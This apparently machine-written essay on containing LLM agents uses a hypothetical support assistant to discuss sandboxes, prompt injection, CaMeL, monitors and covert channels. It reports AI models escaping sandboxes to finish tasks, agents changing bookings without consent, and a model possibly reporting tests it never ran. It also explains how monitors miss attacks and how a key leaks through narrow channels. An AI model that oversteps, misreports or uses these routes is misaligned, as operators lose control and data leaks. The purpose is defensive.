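The cloud version of Codex partly avoids the conflict between secrets and network access. OpenAI runs it in containers with a set-up phase that can use both. Before the agent starts, the system removes the secrets and, unless the user chooses to keep internet access, cuts it off. For its own use of Codex, OpenAI requires the sandbox, allows connections to expected destinations, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

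OpenAI concedes that an agent can still do harm within these limits. A project folder often contains installed packages, such as Prettier, a program that formats source code. The agent could put malicious code into that copy, and the change might not appear in git's list of modified files because git often ignores the folder for installed packages. If the programmer's editor runs Prettier on every save, the malicious code runs outside the sandbox. OpenAI gives this example to explain why it also relies on training and alignment. In that situation, the remaining protection is the model's own good behaviour, which a builder who uses a sandbox would rather not depend on.

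A stronger sandbox would not necessarily solve this. In *External sandboxes for coding agents*, Willison (2026) presents three prototypes that leave the agent on the user's Mac and run its commands in a Linux virtual machine. The only ways out are the folders that the user opens to the virtual machine and a proxy that allows chosen addresses. Willison likes this arrangement because it doesn't depend on a model's judgment and its boundary is easy to audit. But if the user opens the project folder for writing and edits the same project on the Mac, an altered formatter can take the same route as in Codex through that folder, however strong the virtual machine is.

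The builder therefore has to find out who will run or open each file later. One remedy NVIDIA lists is to sandbox the entire development environment, including the editor and everything it starts. The altered formatter and all of the programmer's other tools would then run under the same restrictions as the agent.

### Boundaries for the support assistant

Nobody has an editor open on the files in the support assistant's sandbox, but a build server can create the same risk. Many companies have one that automatically builds and tests every new branch, often with access to passwords for other systems. When the repository gateway stores a proposed change, this server might run code written by a model that has just read a stranger's bug report.

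The builder can exclude these branches from automatic builds or build them in a separate sandbox that holds no secrets. The gateway can also reject changes to build scripts and installed packages. The programmer who reviews the change may still want to try it on his laptop, which these measures don't protect, so he needs a sandbox there too.

The code worker's sandbox runs code that outsiders can influence, so it should be a small virtual machine, or at least have a user-space kernel. A slow sandbox start is acceptable when the customer is waiting for an e-mail. The mail worker only passes text to and from a model and never runs code that the model wrote, so an operating-system process with kernel restrictions should be enough. The mail gateway must run in a separate process.

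The supervisor and the checker could both be Erlang processes in the same run-time system, since the company wrote them and trusts them. But the checker reads text from outside, and a bug like the one with atoms would stop the supervisor just when it was needed. Giving the checker its own run-time system avoids this and adds little overhead.

### Testing with the model left out

Frontier models have escaped weakly configured sandboxes in tests, and Anthropic has seen Claude models leave a sandbox just to complete a task. A builder should therefore test a boundary before putting a model behind it.

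If a builder tests the support assistant by sending it hostile e-mails and nothing bad happens, the builder can't tell whether the boundary held or the model ignored the instructions in the e-mails. Another model or a better e-mail might get a different result.

Fokou avoids this problem in his tests of Parallax, whose validator stands between the model and the programs that carry out its actions. He assumes that an attacker already controls the model completely, so he leaves the model out and sends tool calls straight to the boundary. In its default configuration, Parallax blocked 98.9% of 280 attacks in nine categories, so about three got through. It wrongly blocked no legitimate requests. In the strictest configuration, it blocked all 280 attacks.

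Fokou's method is better evidence than his numbers, because he tested his own system and designers tend to think of the attacks they have already prepared for. Even if the 280 cases were a random sample of all possible attacks, blocking every one would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 1%. (After *n* tests without a failure, the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3/*n*.) Real attackers also don't choose attacks at random, and they can keep using any that works.

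Fokou also assumes that an attacker cannot run code on the host outside the agent system or change the compiled engine. Limiting a test of the validator this way is reasonable, but the tool programs behind it still need testing.

The support assistant's builder can use the same method by replacing each model with a short program that makes the worst requests it can. The program that replaces the code worker tries to open network connections from the sandbox, read the host's files and overwrite the sandbox's settings. The one that replaces the mail worker sends the checker a reply to the wrong address, a bug report with an extra field and ten thousand reports in a minute. Each program should also make ordinary requests, because a checker that refused everything would block every attack but be useless.

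Where possible, evidence that a boundary works should come from the other side of it. To test whether a forbidden connection is blocked, the builder could run a server that records whether anything arrives. An error message inside the sandbox might only mean that the server's address was mistyped.

### Scoring a sandbox from 0 to 4

Such a test covers one installation. For comparing products, there is the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, a scoring scheme that appeared in March 2026 and is still under public review. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes how it works. The scheme divides a sandbox into seven layers: isolation from the host, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over actions, and monitoring. Each layer gets a score for strength:

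- 0: Nothing enforces the limit.
- 1: The limit works only if the program inside cooperates, for example by using the proxy that its settings name.
- 2: Software enforces the limit and the program cannot get around it from inside, but an operator could change it.
- 3: The kernel enforces the limit, and nobody can undo it once it applies.
- 4: The protected resource does not exist inside the sandbox, as when a virtual machine has no network device.

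A second score, from 0 to 3, measures how fine the control is. In the summary on the blog georgebuilds, 1 means an on/off switch, 2 means a list of what to allow or block, and 3 means separate policies for each resource.

The scheme then uses the strength scores to decide which threats are addressed. It counts data theft as addressed if the file, network and credential boundaries all score at least 2. That is a useful minimum, but the support assistant could meet it and still leak data through its replies.

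No single product scores well on every layer, so the scheme's recommendation is to combine products and take the best score for each layer. This only makes sense if the products protect the same processes. For example, combining two excellent sandboxes that contain only an agent's commands still leaves the editor unsandboxed.

Another problem is that nearly all of the project's scores for its 26 products come from documentation. The project does provide a program that checks the claims on a running sandbox, which buyers should use. TechRadar also objects that no layer covers what happens after containment fails, and that the monitoring score doesn't measure how quickly a warning reaches a person. In the same article, TechRadar tried to score the sandbox behind the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, but the public accounts left out most of the necessary details.

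A strength score also doesn't show how much access a list of allowed addresses gives. GitLab, a platform for storing and building code, runs agents in automated jobs that it calls flows. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* describes a list of recommended addresses that is off by default. The list has more than a hundred entries, including public code hosts and cloud storage, and GitLab warns that an agent could use them to get data out. As GitLab explains elsewhere, an agent that takes over an allowed service also gains that service's connections.

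### When the sandbox does not start

GitLab's sandbox limits a flow's network access, lets it write only to its working directory and a temporary folder, and blocks it from reading the user's SSH keys, which can give access to other computers. The sandbox requires Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime, a program that applies these restrictions, and kernel permission to create a separate view of the system.

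If the program is missing or lacks that permission, the flow runs without the sandbox by default, and the job log contains a warning. The network rules no longer apply, so the flow can connect to anything its host machine can reach. Engineers call this failing open, while a system that fails closed refuses to run.

When a boundary fails open, the flow still finishes and its results look normal, so nobody has a reason to search the log for a warning. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out in 1975 that people report and fix a protection mechanism that wrongly refuses access, but ordinary use may never reveal one that wrongly allows it.

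The complaints also make failing open tempting. GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026) describes a June incident in which a change to the default configuration stopped flows from starting when the sandbox was on. Projects with the default set-up could not start any work until GitLab released a fix. An administrator with a deadline might well have switched the sandbox off and forgotten to switch it back on.

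Since version 19.6, GitLab has offered a setting that makes the job fail if the sandbox is unavailable. The local sandbox in GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, behaves this way from the start. According to IlSoftware.it's *GitHub Copilot aggiunge una sandbox locale*, a sandboxed command fails if the computer cannot apply the required policy. Copilot can still propose running a forbidden operation outside the sandbox, but company administrators can remove that option.

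GitLab's stricter setting also has a gap, which the company documents. The setting checks whether the job contains a command with the sandbox program's name. A project that supplies its own container image or set-up script controls which program has that name, so the check can't guarantee isolation there. The set-up script also runs outside the sandbox. GitLab warns that the access token of the user who started the flow is present while the script runs, and that anyone who can edit the project's agent configuration can influence what runs in another user's job. Configuration changes take effect only after they reach the project's main branch, which gives a reviewer a chance to spot them.

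A better check tests what the sandbox does. GitLab suggests running a flow that tests and prints what it can reach, partly because the network rules are easy to misread. For example, a project can add allowed addresses in one mode, but in another the platform ignores them. The output should come directly from the commands, since a model asked to summarise it could report a test that it never ran. GitLab also recommends a firewall on the host, which keeps working if the sandbox fails.

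In the support assistant, the supervisor can run such a check each time it starts a sandbox. Before handing over any work, it runs a small program inside the sandbox that tries to open a forbidden connection and read a forbidden file. If either attempt succeeds, or the program doesn't respond, the supervisor stops the sandbox and notifies an employee. Customers with bug reports then wait longer, but the company can accept that delay for an afternoon.

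## Limiting the messages a model can send and receive

A sandbox that passes its start-up check still has the openings its builder put there. The support assistant needs them because the code worker has to return a result and the mail worker has to send a reply. Ordinary code can restrict the messages that pass through these openings without interpreting their content, by checking each message's form, its place in the conversation, the permission behind it and the origin of its data.

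### Typed messages

Erlang doesn't restrict what kind of message one process sends to another, so a message the receiver has no rule for may go unnoticed until the program runs. *NVLang* (de Oliveira Guerreiro, 2025) presents a language for Erlang's run-time system that is designed to catch such errors earlier. Each actor declares the type of message it accepts. A type describes the permitted values, such as whole numbers or a choice of four words. If a counter accepts only "increment", "add" with a number, "get" and "stop", a program that sends it "hello" does not compile.

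A compiler can't check a model's messages this way, because they don't exist until the model runs. The checker has to test each message as it arrives. For a bug report, it can confirm that the report has exactly the agreed fields, that the part of the product it names is on the allowed list, and that the description of the steps isn't too long.

A well-typed message can still carry a prompt injection if one of its fields accepts free text. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, therefore use two models. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and fills in a form for a privileged model, which alone chooses the system's actions. The form can contain only whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list. The authors also limit the length of lists, because a long list of numbers could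 spell out an instruction.

One of the three test systems that Jacob and colleagues built buys products online and has to consider customer reviews. The quarantined model gives each review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for its relevance. The privileged model sees only the median scores and the number of reviews, so an instruction hidden in a review never reaches it. Attacks stopped working in all three systems. But a fake review can still get a 10, and Jacob and colleagues exclude false information from the attacks they try to prevent.

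### Fixing the order of messages

The code worker's answer "fixed" is always well formed, but the worker should not send it before the tests have run. Session types describe the order of messages, for example "send a number, receive true or false, end", so that a compiler can check whether the programs on both sides follow it. A related technique, typestate, makes the operations available on an object depend on its current state. The OpenSSH monitor enforces a similar order while the program runs, and the order of a model's messages must also be enforced at run time.

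*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) provides a library for limiting which tools a model can call at each step. A developer writes a protocol that defines a set of states and the tools allowed in each. For example, an agent that handles refunds can at first only verify the customer's identity. If that succeeds, it can propose a refund, which only a person can then approve or reject. On every turn, the library offers the model only the tools for the current state and blocks any other call before it has an effect. The library also rejects any protocol with a dead end, so the model always has an allowed way to finish.

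Sikaroudi tested this on 50 simulated airline tasks in which the agent must get an explicit "yes" before changing a booking. The simulated customers first answered something like "just do it and stop asking". An ordinary agent, which had the rule only in its instructions, made changes without a "yes" in 29 of 128 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5 and in 13 of 50 with GPT-4.1, while the Concordat agent never did.

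That zero follows from the design, as Sikaroudi acknowledges, because the same test for "yes" both controls the tools and defines a violation. The ordinary agent's failures are more informative. In the first Haiku run, 8 of the 13 tasks with a violation still received full marks because the booking ended up as expected, so an evaluation based only on results would have missed those violations.

The restriction didn't clearly make the agent perform worse. With Haiku, the restricted agent completed 105 of 128 runs, compared with 112 for the ordinary agent. With GPT-4.1, it completed 22 of 50, compared with 20. Neither difference was statistically significant. The test for consent is crude because it only looks for the word "yes" or a variant, so it would accept "yes, but not that one". Sikaroudi recommends using a button in real systems.

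In the support assistant, the checker can accept "fixed" only after the sandbox has reported a passing test run on the current version of the code. If the worker edits the code again, it has to rerun the tests. This prevents a premature answer, but the tests may not cover the export button.

A fixed order also complicates restarts. Di Giusto and Pérez (2013), in *Session Types with Runtime Adaptation*, modelled Erlang's supervision trees with session types and allowed the system to replace a process only when that process had no open session. Otherwise its partner might wait for an answer that the new process has no record of. This works for planned updates, but a hung worker may never close its session, so the supervisor also needs a way to cancel a session on both sides.

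### Permission for each action

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* recommends treating a language model as an untrusted actor, because nobody can guarantee its decisions in advance. A program outside the model should then determine whether an action is allowed.

A simple permission lets a model use a tool, such as one that sends mail, while a narrower permission also restricts the arguments the model can pass to the tool. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) discusses a banking assistant that reads a bill containing an instruction to pay the attacker as well. A list of allowed payees stops this payment if the attacker's account isn't on it, but it doesn't stop an injected instruction to pay a listed company twice.

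Permissions can also change during a session. The same work describes a monitor that withdraws tools when the model reads untrusted content and restores them only in a new session. The support assistant starts its work by reading a stranger's e-mail, so it couldn't do its job if this withdrew all its tools. But its mail worker only needs to be able to write a reply and fill in a bug report.

AWS's Strands Box, an open-source sandbox from October 2026, combines such rules with operating-system isolation. According to Help Net Security's *Strands Box*, the agent runs inside a kernel-enforced sandbox, and its actions pass through separate checkpoints for shell commands, Python code, tool servers and network traffic. At each checkpoint, a policy engine blocks any action that no rule permits. Marc Brooker of AWS says the sandbox exists to make the policy layer the only way out.

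All four checkpoints write to one history of events, so a rule can depend on what the agent did earlier with a different tool. For example, a rule can block outgoing web requests once the agent has read a file from a customer data folder, whether through a shell command or a Python script. Other rules allow the agent to push code only after the tests pass, or limit payments to $100 a day. In AWS's demonstration, an agent can post up to three messages in ten minutes. If it tries to post a fourth, it gets an error that names the rule, so it can wait instead of trying random alternatives.

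The agent holds only a placeholder for each key that the user has configured. The network checkpoint replaces the placeholder with the real key as the request leaves, much like the proxy in Anthropic's Managed Agents.

The history omits reads and writes in any folder to which the user grants the agent direct access. The operating system enforces that access, but the policy engine receives no record of the reads and writes, so the rule about customer data would never apply to that folder. A user who wants a rule to cover a file has to leave that file out of the direct grants, so that the agent can reach it only through the checkpoints.

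Brooker also admits that Strands Box has more code to trust than a simpler sandbox, including complex interpreters and programs that intercept network protocols. AWS wrote this code in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, and tested it extensively. But Brooker says that "more code means more opportunity for bugs", and that a bug here could let an agent bypass the policy. A small checker is the better choice for the support assistant's mail worker, which needs only two operations. Strands Box makes more sense for the code worker, because nobody can list its commands in advance.

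### Labels on data

A rule that blocks all network traffic after the agent has read one sensitive file also stops requests that have nothing to do with the file. Labels that record where information came from and where it has gone can make the rules more precise.

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, label agents, tools and databases, and track how information moves between them. In their smart-home example, a guest tries to get the agent to open the front door, and a rule can forbid any path from guests' messages to the door controls. Their system, SEAgent, stopped all the attacks in their benchmarks and completed as many tasks as an unprotected agent. In the same evaluation, IsolateGPT's task success fell by up to 34%, much worse than in its own designers' tests. However, Ji, Wu and colleagues were testing their own system, which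 may have favoured it, and SEAgent's protection depends on people attaching the right labels and writing the right rules.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, which labels each value the agent handles and builds on Willison's 2023 proposal for a privileged and a quarantined model. The privileged model writes a complete program before the system opens any untrusted data. An interpreter then runs the program and calls the quarantined model to extract information from text. The privileged model can refer to the result by a variable name but never receives its value.

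*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the two parts of a CaMeL label. "Sources" records where a value came from, and "Readers" records who may see it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that inspects the arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

### One e-mail in CaMeL

Suppose the customer with the broken export button sends the e-mail that also demands the passwords from the configuration file. As with ACE, the only trusted starting point is the operator's standing instruction. The privileged model turns it into a plan:

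```
email  = read_email()
report = ask_quarantined("Extract the bug report", email)
result = repair_code(report)
reply  = ask_quarantined("Write a reply", email, result)
send_email(to=email.sender, body=reply)
```

The interpreter runs the first line and stores the e-mail, recording the customer as its source and the customer and the company's staff as its readers. It then gives the text to the quarantined model. Even if that model obeys the demand for passwords, it can't open the configuration file, because it has no tools. At worst it returns a strange bug report, which the interpreter labels as coming from the customer. The plan doesn't change, and no step in it reads the configuration file, so the reply contains no passwords.

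The labels matter when a plan uses private data. For questions about settings, the operator might want a plan that reads the configuration file and gives it to the quarantined model with the e-mail. The model could then copy the passwords in the file into its draft. But the interpreter has recorded that the draft depends on a file that only staff may read, so the policy denies the call to `send_email` that would send the draft to the customer.

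It would also deny a harmless reply that mentioned only the export setting, because the label applies to the whole file. The builder could move the harmless settings to a separate file, or let an employee release such replies.

An attacker can still influence the content of the reply. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that a fixed plan can't stop injected text from altering the content of an e-mail the plan sends. The customer could get the quarantined model to write that he will receive a refund in a reply sent in the company's name.

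CaMeL's policies run at each tool call, so a policy can stop a plan after some of its calls have already run. Nikolaou and colleagues check the plan before any tool runs. Their system translates the plan into a finite set of states and uses a model checker, a program that searches every path through those states. One rule might forbid the plan from sending a message to an address from an untrusted source. Another might require that every ticket the plan opens is eventually closed, which no check of a single call can establish. If a path breaks a rule, the system describes that path to the privileged model and asks for a better plan. The system simplifies loops to keep the search finite, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

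### What CaMeL costs and what it stops

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with five models in systems where one agent delegates work to others. On average, 12.9% of the prompt injections succeeded without CaMeL, and 0.2% succeeded with CaMeL in each agent. The paper's extension, multi-CaMeL, stopped all of them in 949 attacked tasks per model.

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how the defenses affected task completion on a separate set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two. They ran all these tests without data policies, so the figures reflect the effect of fixing the plan in advance. Adding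 policies could stop more attacks but could also block more legitimate work.

Most of the failures came from fixing the plan before seeing any data. In some tasks, it became clear that another step was needed only after a tool had returned its result. An ordinary agent can add that step, but CaMeL can follow only the paths already in its program. Someone also has to document the format of every tool's output in advance, because the privileged model writes code for data it hasn't seen. CaMeL is also significantly slower than defences based on prompts or filters, according to *ToolFence* (2026).

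GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in this benchmark without CaMeL, so giving up 13 points of task success for no measured gain would be hard to justify. But Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might still work, and they cite a large public competition in which every frontier model sometimes failed. CaMeL protects the plan no matter how persuasive the injected text is. That protection may be worth the lost task success for an assistant that can send money, but it probably isn't for one that sorts mail.

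The few attacks that got past the individual CaMeL agents matter for anyone who divides a system into processes. In a demonstration, Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a main agent to send a coworker a summary of job applications. A database agent returned the applications, which contained an instruction to e-mail them to an outside address. Both agents treated this text as untrusted data and kept to their plans. But the main agent then included the text in its request to a third agent, which sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as trusted and planned an extra e-mail to the attacker.

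Every agent had followed its own rules, but the data had become an instruction when one agent passed it to another. Multi-CaMeL prevents this by splitting each request into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter keeps anything that depends on a tool's output out of the instruction, and the variables keep their labels as they move between agents.

The support assistant has the same weakness if the code worker treats the customer's bug report as its task. The builder can instead give the worker the fixed instruction "repair the fault in `report`" and pass the report as a variable. But then the privileged model has to plan the repair without information about what is broken.

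CaMeL's labels can also miss a dependency. Suppose a program sets `urgent` to "no" and changes it to "yes" if the e-mail mentions a lawyer. If the e-mail doesn't mention one, the program skips the change, and `urgent` may keep its trusted label even though its value depends on the e-mail. Multi-CaMeL has the same fault because it uses the same interpreter, so its guarantee depends on better tracking than its current code provides.

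### What a builder can prove about the checker

Tests can find such faults but can't show that none remain. For a small checker, a proof can do more. In 1974, Hewitt published a principle for proving things about actors, now known as actor induction. It has two conditions:

1. The actor has a property *P* when it is created.
2. If it has *P* when it processes one message, it still has *P* when it processes the next.

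If both hold, the actor always has *P*. This is ordinary mathematical induction, with messages in place of numbers.

Take a checker that handles replies to a single e-mail. It stores the sender's address, which it got from the mail gateway when it started, and a count of the replies it has passed on. The property to prove is that the count is correct, that it is never more than one, and that any reply went to the stored address. At the start, the count is zero and the checker has passed on nothing, so the property holds. After that, a message from the mail worker can lead to only three outcomes:

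- If the message is not a well-formed reply, the checker discards it and changes nothing.
- If the message is a well-formed reply and the count is zero, the checker sends the text to the stored address, ignores any other address in the message, and sets the count to one.
- If the message is a well-formed reply and the count is one, the checker discards it.

Each outcome preserves the property, so the property always holds. The proof does not depend on who writes the messages, so it remains valid even if an attacker completely controls the model.

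Nobody can prove a useful property of the model, such as "it never obeys an instruction in a customer's e-mail". The proof would have to cover every possible e-mail and the billions of numbers that the model learned in training. It isn't clear how to define obedience precisely enough to start. The model's context also makes each failure worse, because an instruction that gets through once can affect how the model handles everything that follows.

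The proof about the checker assumes that the code, the compiler and the run-time system all work as the builder expects, and it covers only one running checker. If the checker crashes after sending a reply, its replacement starts with a count of zero and could send another, unless it first reads the correct count from the session log. A broken network connection could also leave two checkers running, and each could send one reply without violating the proven property. The builder then has to prove the property for the whole system, for example by having the mail gateway refuse a second reply to the same e-mail.

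### How much a narrow channel can carry

A checker that accepts only a few fixed messages can still let information through, because the sender can encode data in its choice of message. A field with *n* allowed values carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so one with 8 values carries at most 3 bits.

Suppose a 256-bit signing key is still in the repository's history, and an injected instruction causes the code worker to leak it through its results. The mail worker puts each result in a reply, which the attacker reads. If each result is a single field with 8 possible values, it carries 3 bits, so leaking the key takes 86 messages. If the results can contain free text, the key fits in 39 characters, because each of the 95 printable characters on a standard English keyboard carries about 6.57 bits.

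| What the checker allows in one message | Most bits it can carry | Messages for a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| One of 3 results | 1.58 | 162 |
| One of 8 values | 3 | 86 |
| Ten fields with 8 values each | 30 | 9 |
| A whole number of up to 78 digits | 259 | 1 |
| 39 printable characters | 256 | 1 |

Jacob and colleagues exclude free text to keep instructions away from the privileged model, and sending a number instead does that well. But a whole number with many digits can still leak information, so if the builder wants to prevent leaks too, every number needs a narrow range.

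The code worker can return one of three results for each bug report, so the attacker needs at least 162 reports to get all 256 bits. If the mail gateway accepts five reports a day from each address, this takes 33 days, unless the attacker has many addresses. He could also stop after 137 reports, which can carry 216 bits, and use a computer to try the about one trillion possibilities for the remaining 40 bits.

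These figures assume that the attacker learns only the result. If he can also distinguish 16 delays before it arrives, there are 48 possible combinations, and leaking the key takes only 46 messages. The delay is one of Lampson's covert channels, and the checker can remove most of it by releasing results at fixed times. A series of refusals can also reveal private information. Peters-Gill and colleagues mention this risk in the original CaMeL, which retries failed plans. Their own version doesn't retry.

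A narrow channel protects long secrets much better than short ones. The code worker can leak a four-digit code in only 9 results, and the answer to "Does this company have a contract with my competitor?" in one. The builder has to keep such short secrets away from the worker entirely.

### Work that needs free text

The support assistant could replace more of its free text with structured data, as Jacob and colleagues did in a calendar assistant that negotiates meetings by e-mail. The calendar assistant's quarantined model converts each reply into a list of fixed time slots, which is all the privileged model needs to choose a time. The meeting's description can still contain free text, because the privileged model copies it into the calendar without reading it.

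Repairing code is harder. In their third system, a quarantined agent reads the bug report and investigates a copy of the repository. It passes on a category for the bug, the likely size of the repair and a list of suspicious places in the code, each with a file number and line numbers. A planner that has not seen the report then writes three plans. A quarantined judge that has seen the report picks one by number, and a privileged agent carries it out on a clean copy of the repository.

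This shows the privileged agent where to look, but the form has little room for what the customer wanted. If the export fails only for file names with a comma, the form can show which code writes the file, but not whether the customer expects the comma to be kept or removed. The quarantined agent also has to run commands to investigate, so it needs its own sandbox.

Fixed fields are enough when the receiver only has to sort, count or choose from known options, and the receiver doesn't need to read text that it only stores or forwards. Free text is necessary when the receiver has to understand something the builder couldn't list in advance, such as unusual bug reports, replies to customers, summaries, translations or program code. Code is included because a checker can confirm that a proposed change is valid code but not that it does what the customer needs.

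In the support assistant, the reply, the proposed change and the description of the steps remain free text. A checker can limit their length and destination, but a person or another model has to judge what they mean.

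## How far a supervisor can judge what a message means

A supervisor can act on a harmful message only if something detects the harm in time. In the support assistant, the checker has to do this by seeing each message, parsing it (splitting it into the parts that its format defines) and predicting its effects. Seeing and parsing a model's messages is usually easy, but predicting their effects is much harder.

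### Seeing, parsing and predicting

Whether a checker sees every message depends on how the builder connects the processes. The support assistant's checker sees everything that a worker sends to the other worker or to a gateway, but not the commands that the code worker runs in its sandbox. OpenAI made a similar choice for Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and never went to a reviewer. Leaving such actions unchecked is reasonable as long as the sandbox contains them.

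Parsing is a matter of form, and a perfectly formed message can still do damage. Take the export that fails for names with a comma, and suppose the code worker proposes this line:

```
filename = title.replace(",", "") + ".csv"
```

The checker can confirm that this is valid code in a permitted file and that the tests pass. But if a customer has reports called "Sales 1,2" and "Sales 12", both exports are now named "Sales 12.csv", and the second may overwrite the first. A reader can't see this from the line alone and would have to know what titles customers use and what the program does when a file already exists.

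A reply can leak a fact without stating it. Suppose a company called Halden is a customer, and a competitor complains by email that "the Halden discount is missing from the price table". The code worker finds a discount rule for Halden, repairs it and returns "fixed". The mail worker then replies that the next release will contain the correction, which reveals to the competitor that Halden gets a discount. A filter that searches replies for customers' names would miss this leak, because the competitor supplied the name and the reply doesn't repeat it.

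### Text whose effect depends on the reader

A programmer can find out what the message "store" does to Armstrong's translator by reading the rule for "store". This works for any classic message handler, because its code defines what happens for each type of message.

The harness puts a bug report into the model's context, where the text can work as information, as an instruction, or as both, because the model has no separate code for handling bug reports. An honest report might say "Delete the export folder, then press Export". A programmer would read this as steps to reproduce the bug, but the code worker might delete the folder. Pirch and colleagues describe the same problem with skills, whose text can lead to different tool calls depending on the surrounding context, the model and the task.

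The checker therefore cannot judge a message without information about who will read it. Ziv Karliner, who runs Pillar Security, argues in an SC Media commentary that an agent's security boundary has to include every system that can receive, trust or act on its output.

Ordinary commands can have this problem too. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean`, which follows instructions in a project's Makefile. In one project it deletes files that the next build will recreate, and in another the source code and the git history. A checker that sees only the command can't tell which will happen.

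*Cordon* (2026) gives a general form of this limit. Let *H* be a history of events that ends in a harmful action, *H′* one that ends in a permitted action, and π(*H*) the part of a history that the checker observes. If π(*H*) = π(*H′*), the checker must give both the same answer, so it is wrong about one of them. Even a cleverer checker would be wrong about one unless it observed more. For `make clean`, it can read the Makefile, but nobody can read a model's billions of parameters in the same way to find out how it will interpret a bug report.

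### Fixed rules and trained classifiers

Unlike the model it judges, a fixed rule has no training that an attacker can exploit and cannot be persuaded by text. But it covers only the cases its author anticipated. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allow any Python program, which can do almost anything.

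Rules can also be too strict. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) gives the example of `grep -rn -colour pat`, a valid search command with an option that looks misspelt. A simple rule would reject it. The paper proposes letting a rule abstain when it can't be sure, so that the command goes ahead. This avoids the false alarm but would also let through a harmful command that the rule doesn't recognise.

A trained classifier is a model that sorts text into categories such as safe and unsafe. It can detect a dangerous request even when the wording matches no rule, but like the worker, it was trained on examples and can misclassify an unusual case.

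Wu, Chen and colleagues compared six existing approval systems, including three classifiers and a rule-based checker that passes unclear cases to a model. In 102 tasks, a harmless-looking command started a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. Between 35.3% and 94.1% of these tasks ended in harm, depending on the system. Each task also had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Systems that relied on text tended to block both versions or neither, which is *Cordon*'s limit in practice. On SABER, a broader set of 682 tasks, the six systems let between 14.8% and 21.2% end in harm.

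### Models and people as judges

A second model can judge whether an action fits what the user asked for. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the version that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes) reviews the agent's actions. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt, and reasons at length only if its first answer is to block. In Codex, a separate agent reviews requests to act outside the sandbox.

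Anthropic also tested people. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured.

| Judge | Harmful cases in the test | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, early version | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% |
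| Auto mode, early version | 1,000 invented attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | 1,053 dangerous commands | 11% |
| People | The same 1,053 commands | 86.4% |
| Codex reviewer | Invented actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 9.7% |
| Codex reviewer | Invented prompt injections | 0.7% |

Both models rarely block actions they should allow. The early auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls, and the Codex reviewer refused 0.9% of actions that users had approved.

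These are the developers' own figures, and the most realistic test is also the smallest, with 52 cases, so its 17% miss rate is compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 30%. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a stress test of 128 deliberately ambiguous requests in which auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions. Many of them were file edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without a check by its judge. This is a second-hand account of unusually hard cases, but it suggests that the miss rate depends heavily on how clear the user's request is.

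Anthropic's own analysis also points to unclear requests. In most of the misses it examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to overwrite the branch's history, but the judge treated this as permission. Anthropic tried to fix the problem with better instructions but found none whose benefits outweighed their drawbacks.

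The text a judge reads can also mislead it. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations and all tool results before its judge sees the session, so that neither the agent nor a hostile web page can influence the verdict with arguments. Anthropic accepts that the judge then cannot tell whether the agent looked up the name of a job or invented it. The support assistant can't use this measure for replies, because the text of the e-mail is the action the judge has to assess, and text that persuades the customer may also persuade the judge.

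A judge and a worker from the same developer may make the same mistakes. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) describes a code reviewer at OpenAI that is part of the same model that writes the code. Suppose the worker puts a fault into 10% of its changes and the reviewer misses 10% of faults. If their errors are independent, 1% of changes contain an unnoticed fault. If the reviewer misses exactly the kind of fault that the worker makes, the share could be close to 10%. Giving the reviewer the whole repository and letting it run code helps, according to OpenAI, because it then has evidence that the writer may not have used.

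Although people don't share a model's training, Anthropic's study suggests that they rarely catch its mistakes. The testers had blocked 137 of the 937 commands that auto mode blocked (about 15%) and 6 of the 116 that it missed (about 5%), so some commands seem to be hard for both to judge. Together, they would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

The testers also got worse with practice, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They had less to lose than a programmer working on their own code, and Anthropic still recommends careful human review for important systems. People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of single permission requests, although some surely reject a plan because they want something else, not because it is dangerous. The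 support assistant's programmer should therefore review one finished change per bug, with the customer's report next to it, instead of every command.

### Reading the model's reasoning

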